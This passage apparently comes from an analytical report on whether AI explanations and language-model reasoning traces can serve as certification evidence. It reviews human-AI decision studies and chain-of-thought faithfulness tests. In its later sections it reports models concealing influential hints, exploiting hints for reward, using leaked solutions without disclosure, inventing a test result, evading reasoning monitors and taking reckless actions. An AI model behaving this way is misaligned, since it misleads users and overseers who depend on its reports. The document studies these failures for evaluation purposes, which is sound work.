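*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test in medicine. The researchers asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model and six with one. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map over the chest X-ray.

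| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the points of accuracy lost to the biased model. The interval for that difference is −2.7 to 7.2, so the study does not rule out a moderate benefit. But clinicians were clearly less accurate with the biased model and its heat maps than with no model.

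*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A developer who saw a hundred such maps would probably notice that the model was responding to bones, but a clinician sees one patient at a time, and a bright patch over a rib on a single map could mean many things. The same explanations can therefore be good evidence for certification even if they do little to help clinicians catch errors.

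### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had made explanations look better than they were. They list eight studies in which explanations improved people's performance, but in all eight the model would have done better alone. In one, on predicting loan defaults, people with the model's help scored 0.682 on a scale where people alone scored 0 and the model alone scored 1. This average doesn't measure how often people accepted a wrong prediction.

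In such studies, people can improve just by agreeing with the model more often. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or answered the law-school questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model gave 88%, which was not a significant change.

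On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people less accurate when the model was wrong but often more accurate when it was right, so the two effects roughly cancelled out in the average. On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the model's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy.

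### When checking is easier than doing the task

People have little reason to study an explanation if studying it takes as long as doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line drawn from the start to the suggested exit, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

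On small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to over-reliance, but it reduced it on large ones (50 by 50 squares), because following a line is much quicker than solving a large maze. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did with no explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

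In the most extreme version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that people will reject an error they can plainly see. But software has to detect the illegal move before it can colour the line, and a designer who could detect errors that reliably would do better to block them automatically than to show them to an operator.

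The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations because the explanation for every wrong answer had a visible flaw. Few explanations in medicine or lending reveal errors this way. A heat map can show a doctor which part of an X-ray affected the output, but the doctor still has to read the X-ray to find out whether the patient has pneumonia. The closest equivalent to the line in the maze is an explanation that refers to something the user can check quickly, such as the runway corners in the visual landing system's display.

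### When the person knows something the model doesn't

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations to compare experiments that scored performance differently. People with a model did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, although the researchers found signs that journals had favoured studies with this result. The combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

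Neither an explanation nor a confidence level from the model made a significant difference. This is good evidence that adding an explanation does not reliably help, but weaker evidence about any particular explanation, because the experiments varied greatly and the analysis grouped all kinds of explanation together.

What did matter was who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the model, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the model outperformed people, the combination fell short of the model by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks:

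| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where involving a person made the results worse on average. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents rare but severe errors can still be worth having, even if average accuracy falls.

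A person who is less accurate than a model overall can still know a decisive fact that the model lacks. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) included such a case in an experiment with 32 professional pilots. In a flight simulator, the pilots learned that Hamburg airport had closed, and one version of an assistance system recommended diverting to Hanover, which was close and had good ground connections. The system did not account for traffic, but other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and could fill it.

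That version of the system explained its recommendations by marking in yellow or red any criterion that an airport barely met or failed. These marks could not have warned the pilots about traffic, because traffic wasn't one of the criteria. The most useful explanation the pilots received was probably the researchers' statement that the system ignored anything missing from its table. A list of what a model leaves out is short, easy to verify and quick to compare with what the user knows.

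### When there is time

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but made no recommendations. The aim was to let pilots form a plan before anything went wrong. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that these continuous hints led to less over-reliance than recommendations did, with similar decision times. Only about eight pilots used each version, so this result is suggestive at best.

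Pilots decided faster only when they had both the hints and the recommendations. They had already thought about the surrounding airports, so they did not have to stop and review a recommendation that appeared during an emergency. This fits EASA's view that much of an explanation should come before the decision. However, none of these experiments compared people with plenty of time to people with little, so the effect of time pressure itself remains uncertain.

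### What the newest experiments add

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, some alone and others with help from GPT-4, which much stronger language models have since surpassed. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its answer with little or no explanation.

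The figures only partly support Spitzer and colleagues' claim that the gain came from radiologists judging better whether the advice was correct. Step-by-step reasoning did almost nothing to reduce over-reliance. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain answer. Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. In the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

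A third format, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, did harm. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time, perhaps because a list of five looks complete. Yet they rated all the formats about equally helpful, which is another reason to distrust such ratings. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group.

Other studies of professionals are less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised this to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. In air traffic control, Westin and colleagues (2022) gave 34 controllers advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft,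 varying how personalised and how transparent it was. Personalisation affected whether controllers accepted the advice, while transparency had no overall effect. Controllers may therefore judge advice largely by whether it resembles what they would have done, which would not help them catch a model's mistake that they would also have made.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that when both the model and people reading radiology reports were wrong, explanations of the model's answer shifted people towards the right one. But the recent experiments as a whole add strong evidence that the format of an explanation matters and little evidence that explanations help professionals catch more errors, so they do not overturn the earlier findings.

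### Are the explanations poor, or the users untrained?

Defenders of explanations can argue that these experiments tested crude explanations on people who had never learned to read them. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did not know that a model could be systematically biased, and the researchers thought training or written explanations might work better. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several users complained that the factors listed in the explanations made no physiological sense.

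Bansal and colleagues tested the first half of this reply by having a person write or select the explanations. On the beer and book reviews, these were not significantly better than the computer's. On the law-school questions, where people wrote all the explanations, they helped no more than showing the model's confidence. This is less surprising given that the researchers also had to write a supporting argument for each wrong answer, and a well-written one is more likely to mislead. Improving explanations helps if it makes them easier to check, as the mazes showed, but not if it only makes them more polished.

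There is less evidence on training. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave everyone practice with the AI and immediate feedback on their answers, and the written directions still didn't help. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment got feedback after each of 50 reviews. So a little practice is not enough. But nobody in these experiments received weeks of instruction in how a particular system fails, which is closer to what an airline could provide. The reply could still be right about pilots, but an applicant who relies on it should have to show that the training works.

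### A trial that a certifier could require

Aviation already routinely tests people on exercises they haven't seen before. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted a UK course for trainee controllers to assess AI agents. Each agent handles three 30-minute simulations that its developers have never seen. Instructors grade its performance in areas such as safety and planning, and it must be satisfactory in every area to pass. The agents work alone, so a test of whether explanations help people catch errors would have to add human users.

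A simulator trial could test the explanations from the system that recommends diversion airports. Pilots would be randomly assigned to handle emergencies with no system, with recommendations only, or with recommendations and the explanations that the applicant intends to sell. The authority would write the scenarios and keep them secret. Zhang and colleagues note that most diversion decisions have no single right answer, so a panel of independent pilots should agree beforehand that each seeded error is dangerous, such as a recommendation to land on a runway that is too short for an aircraft with failed brakes. The applicant's own software should produce the explanation for each wrong recommendation, because a specially written one could make the error easier or harder to spot than it would be in service.

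It is hard to decide how many errors a trial should include. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on urgent medical decisions, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, to get enough errors without making people distrust the system. But pilots who see one error in four will be more alert than pilots whose system fails once a year. A more realistic trial would give each pilot eleven good recommendations and one dangerous one, at an unpredictable point in the second half. The pilots in the Zhang experiment completed three scenarios in about 90 minutes, including briefing and interview, so twelve would take roughly a day.

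With 49 pilots in each group, the pass criterion could have three parts:

- At most one of the 49 pilots with explanations follows the dangerous recommendation.
- Significantly fewer of them follow it than in the group with recommendations only.
- When the recommendation is good, their decisions are no worse than that group's, within a margin agreed in advance.

The first part limits over-reliance. If 10% of all pilots would follow the dangerous recommendation, the system would have less than a 4% chance of passing. Even at 5%, it would have only a 29% chance, while at 1% it would have a 91% chance. The second part tests whether the explanations reduce over-reliance. If 25% of pilots would follow the dangerous recommendation without explanations and 5% with them, a test with groups of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If hardly anyone follows it in either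 group, the system may be safe, but the applicant cannot cite the explanations as the reason. The third part prevents a system from passing if its explanations make pilots reject every recommendation.

The group with no system shows whether pilots would have chosen the dangerous airport anyway. The authority would need 147 pilots who see explanations to apply the same limit separately to three kinds of error. Otherwise it would have to show each pilot three errors, which would make the pilots more alert.

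A fourth group could receive false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a check, in which researchers shuffled the features and their contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If pilots reject the dangerous recommendation just as often with shuffled explanations, the benefit of the real ones did not come from their content.

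## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning serve as evidence?

The radiologists who made better diagnoses after reading GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning could not tell whether it described how the model had reached its answer. A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time, based on the text so far. It can write out steps before it answers (a *reasoning trace*) or justify the answer afterwards. Either way, the user gets reasons in plain sentences without a separate explanation method. But the model generates these sentences the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe the calculation behind the answer.

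A reasoning trace can influence the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards, because the model takes the steps it has written as input when it writes the answer. To find out whether the trace did influence the answer, researchers can alter it. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 = 408, and researchers change the 408 to 418 before the model gives its answer. If the model still answers 408, its answer did not depend on that step. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Lanham and others ran such tests on Claude models, and that the influence of the written steps on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

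### The hint test

The most common test of a trace checks whether it mentions a hint that changed the model's answer. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer changes to that option, the researcher counts the hint as the cause and checks whether the trace gives it as a reason. Suppose a hint changes 30 answers out of 100, and 12 of those 30 traces do so. The faithfulness rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 questions are excluded because a trace need not mention a hint that had no effect.

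Turpin and others showed in 2023 that suggested answers and similar cues could change a model's answers without appearing in its stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and others tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, the stated reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed trace is not necessarily more faithful. When a model had learned in training to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

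Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a hint written into the prompt changed the answer. Young scored these cases in two ways. The first was to search the reasoning trace for telltale phrases and pass the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The second was to ask a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

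| Hint | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by single judge |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

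The two methods differ most on the expert's opinion. A trace might include a professor's preference for option B but give other reasons for choosing B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the single judge may not, because the argument doesn't appear to rely on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the phrase search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under the single judge, with 68.3%.

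According to the single judge, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and others had found. Young suggests the difference is partly due to the new hints being more explicit, and that the model may also have been updated and the judge may have been more lenient. An applicant could therefore raise its score considerably by choosing obvious hints.

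The test also assumes that the hint caused every change to the hinted answer, but some answers might change after any change to the prompt's wording. If this happened on 6% of questions and the new answers were spread evenly over three wrong options, 2% of answers would match the hint by chance. In a test where 20% of answers switched to the hinted option, a tenth of those switches would then be due to chance, and omitting the hint from their traces would be accurate. An assessor could estimate this effect by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint.

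### What the user sees

Many of the acknowledgements never reach the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of 12 such models, examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models mentioned the hint only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in about a third, and in neither in 11.8%. An investigator with the full record would therefore find the hint in most cases, but a user who saw only the answer usually would not. If a lender copied its model's final answer into a credit notice, the notice could omit a principal reason that appeared in the trace.

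Tests that use hints pointing to wrong answers may also overstate how often models disclose the hints they use. Young mentions a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Helpful cues are a particular concern for certifiers because a cue that gives the right answer during testing raises the test score, as the source tags did for the horse classifier.

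Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the safety and abilities of its model Claude Mythos 5.1, includes a test with helpful cues, in which the model received programming tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same package. The model used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Some earlier Claude models had higher rates and others had lower ones, but the sample was too small to distinguish Mythos 5.1 statistically from the lower ones. The test concerned the final message, so it does not show whether the reasoning trace mentioned the source. An assessor who took such a solution as evidence of programming skill would be misled, even though reusing an existing fix may be sensible at work.

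### Useful but incomplete

Defenders of traces can accept these results and still want assessors to read the traces. As Young reports, Baker and others argue that a trace can be very informative about misconduct even if it is not a faithful account of the whole calculation. This is a good reason to use traces to find faults. If a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 20 of 1,000 runs and its traces reveal 12 of them, anyone who reads all the traces will discover the problem.

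A clean trace is much weaker evidence about the run it comes from. In this example, eight of the 988 runs with clean-looking traces still contain the shortcut, so reading a clean trace lowers the estimated risk for that run only from 2% to 0.8%. Reading more traces also helps less if the omissions are concentrated in one kind of fault. In Young's study, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of all influential hints, but only 16.7% of those that appealed to an answer it had supposedly given earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's models could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, which further weakens the evidence from a clean trace.

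### Scores for explanations in sentences

The hint test covers only reasons that somebody has planted. Other measures are meant to score any explanation a model writes, but they can disagree with each other, as measures for feature attributions can. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two of the measures for written explanations on four older models.

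The first measure uses a version of the explanation edited slightly to support a different answer. In a new session, the model receives this version and answers the original question again. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation passes. The second measure averages three scores, which test whether questions the model generates from the explanation can be answered from it, whether rewriting the explanation changes the model's answer, and whether the model recognises that it lacks information once the words it named as important are removed.

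The two measures conflicted on about half the explanations, but this figure depends on the pass marks, so it doesn't show that the measures agree only by chance. Dhaini and colleagues passed only the top quarter of explanations on the second measure. If three-quarters passed on the first, the results would conflict for at least half, even if both measures ranked every explanation in the same order. The models were also explaining the correct answers to questions they had first got wrong, because the researchers wanted good examples to put in prompts. The study is therefore better evidence about the measures than about how faithfully models explain their own answers.

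A more basic weakness of the editing test is that it shows only that an explanation can steer the model, not that the explanation describes how the model reached its original answer. A model that followed any text it was given would pass even with invented explanations.

### Testing an explanation by its predictions

A better test is to use the explanation to predict how the model will handle new cases, then run the model on them. Suppose a language model sorts maintenance reports, and its explanation for sending one to the engine shop is that the report contained the words "oil on the fan blades". This implies that a similar report about dust on the cabin seats would go elsewhere. If that report also goes to the engine shop, the explanation has failed one test.

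*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun et al., 2026) automates this test. An evaluator, itself a language model, reads an explanation, chooses five tests that each change a particular detail, and predicts what the explained model will do in each. A program then makes the changes and runs the model. The score is the fraction of predictions that are correct, which the evaluator doesn't judge.

In the main experiment, a language model explained the moves of three networks that played a survival game with different goals. The language model was explaining other models, but Yanda Chen and others had proposed the same kind of test in 2024 for language models that explain themselves. The benchmark contained 41 scenarios, each with a question such as why a network had made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

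| How the language model wrote the explanation | Predictions correct | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| With tools such as SHAP | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| With tools, then a general review of its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| With tools, then a test of specific claims | 0.46 | 0.97 |

A display of the tools' raw output scored 0.20. Translating that output into fluent sentences therefore made it much easier to read but no more faithful, and asking the language model to review its own draft achieved almost nothing. Testing claims on the network did help. For example, to test a claim that the network had made a pickaxe to gather iron, the software could remove the iron from the scene. If the network still made the pickaxe, the claim was dropped or rewritten. The version with these tests required about two and a half times as much text processing as the version without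 them.

Even the best method got fewer than half of the predictions right. Kim and colleagues warn that 0.46 is not the fraction of true statements in an explanation, because the evaluator chooses different tests for each explanation. An explanation that makes a few safe claims may get an easier test than one that describes the model's strategy in detail. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test situations, which a certifier could keep secret from the applicant. The main experiment used the same language model as explainer and evaluator, and did not test whether the explanations helped people make predictions.

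Correct predictions can also come from general knowledge. On three well-known tabular datasets, a language model without explanation tools scored 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. It could often predict how a diabetes or credit model would behave because it knew which factors usually matter. On the COMPAS data, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.54 when the researchers retrained the classifier without the number of prior crimes. A certifier should therefore include cases where a faulty model would behave differently than common sense suggests.

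### What a look inside the model could add

All of these tests measure a model's external behavior. Developers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers that the network's units compute as they process an input. Lee and colleagues argue that this examination, if done rigorously, is itself a form of evaluation. It could help developers repair known faults, find bad reasoning behind good answers, and predict failures that no existing test covers.

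One of their examples is a program that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose researchers find a unit that is active whenever the program does this, but every doctor in their data is a man. The unit might respond to the profession or to a statement that the person is male. Only the first would suggest that the program infers people's sex from their jobs. To find out which it is, researchers need to test the unit on sentences that separate the two, such as sentences about male nurses. Without such tests, their interpretation is little more than a guess.

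Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive of behaviour, and none clearly met all three standards. They cite a case in which researchers found an internal feature linked to refusals in chat conversations, but it did not work the same way on ordinary web text. Internal findings, like any other explanation, need testing in the conditions where people will use the model.

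Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a newer tool, for which the company trained Claude to explain its own activations in sentences. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. This use is convincing because the researchers could inspect the data rather than trust the tool's description.

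Anthropic also used the tool on Mythos 5.1 to look for differences between the model's internal state and what it wrote. In one conversation, an early version of the model rewrote a game's computer opponent and reported that the second strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, though the model had no means of running code. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations at that point referred to an invented experiment.

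An assessor could have proved the report false from the conversation alone, since no test had taken place. The internal evidence also suggests that the network represented the result as invented while presenting it as real. But a trained language model also wrote the tool's description, so the description needs its own evidence of faithfulness. In this analysis, a Claude-based investigator read the descriptions and Claude grouped the findings before people reviewed the groups. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier report, raises the general concern that evaluators from the same family as the model may agree because they share its assumptions.

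### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers have begun to include such findings in the documents they publish with a new model. Anthropic tried several internal methods as practical tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In the summary of its alignment assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user and, according to internal analyses, represented those actions as transgressive at the time.

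The internal findings in the report on Mythos 5.1 did not change Anthropic's risk rating. The analysis, which covered mostly conversations that monitoring had already flagged, found several kinds of mismatch, including invented results and important caveats that the model left out. Anthropic judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. It did raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but because of what models had done in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

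Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that this risk is still low for the next model, but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed its next threshold for biological risk. A certifier should likewise ask what finding from internal evidence would have delayed the release. If the developer cannot name one, it is hard to judge how much weight the absence of such a finding deserves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in behavioural tests does not establish reliability across settings.

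### What a certifier could conclude

For the model that sorts maintenance reports, a certifier could require a hint test based on the actual work. The applicant might add a note to the reports saying that a senior mechanic favours the engine shop, and count how often the model acknowledges the note when the note changes its decision. As with pilots reading a warning, 29 changed decisions would be enough to support a rate above 90% if the model acknowledged the note every time. If the note changes one decision in five, the test needs about 145 reports.

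A pass would show that the model usually discloses this kind of cue in this kind of report. It would not show that the model would disclose a cue nobody had thought to plant, or that the rest of its trace describes how it reached the decision. If a trace mentions an improper reason, the certifier should take it seriously but still check it by removing the cue and running the model again. A trace that gives only good reasons shows that the model can produce an acceptable justification, which it might also do for a wrong decision.
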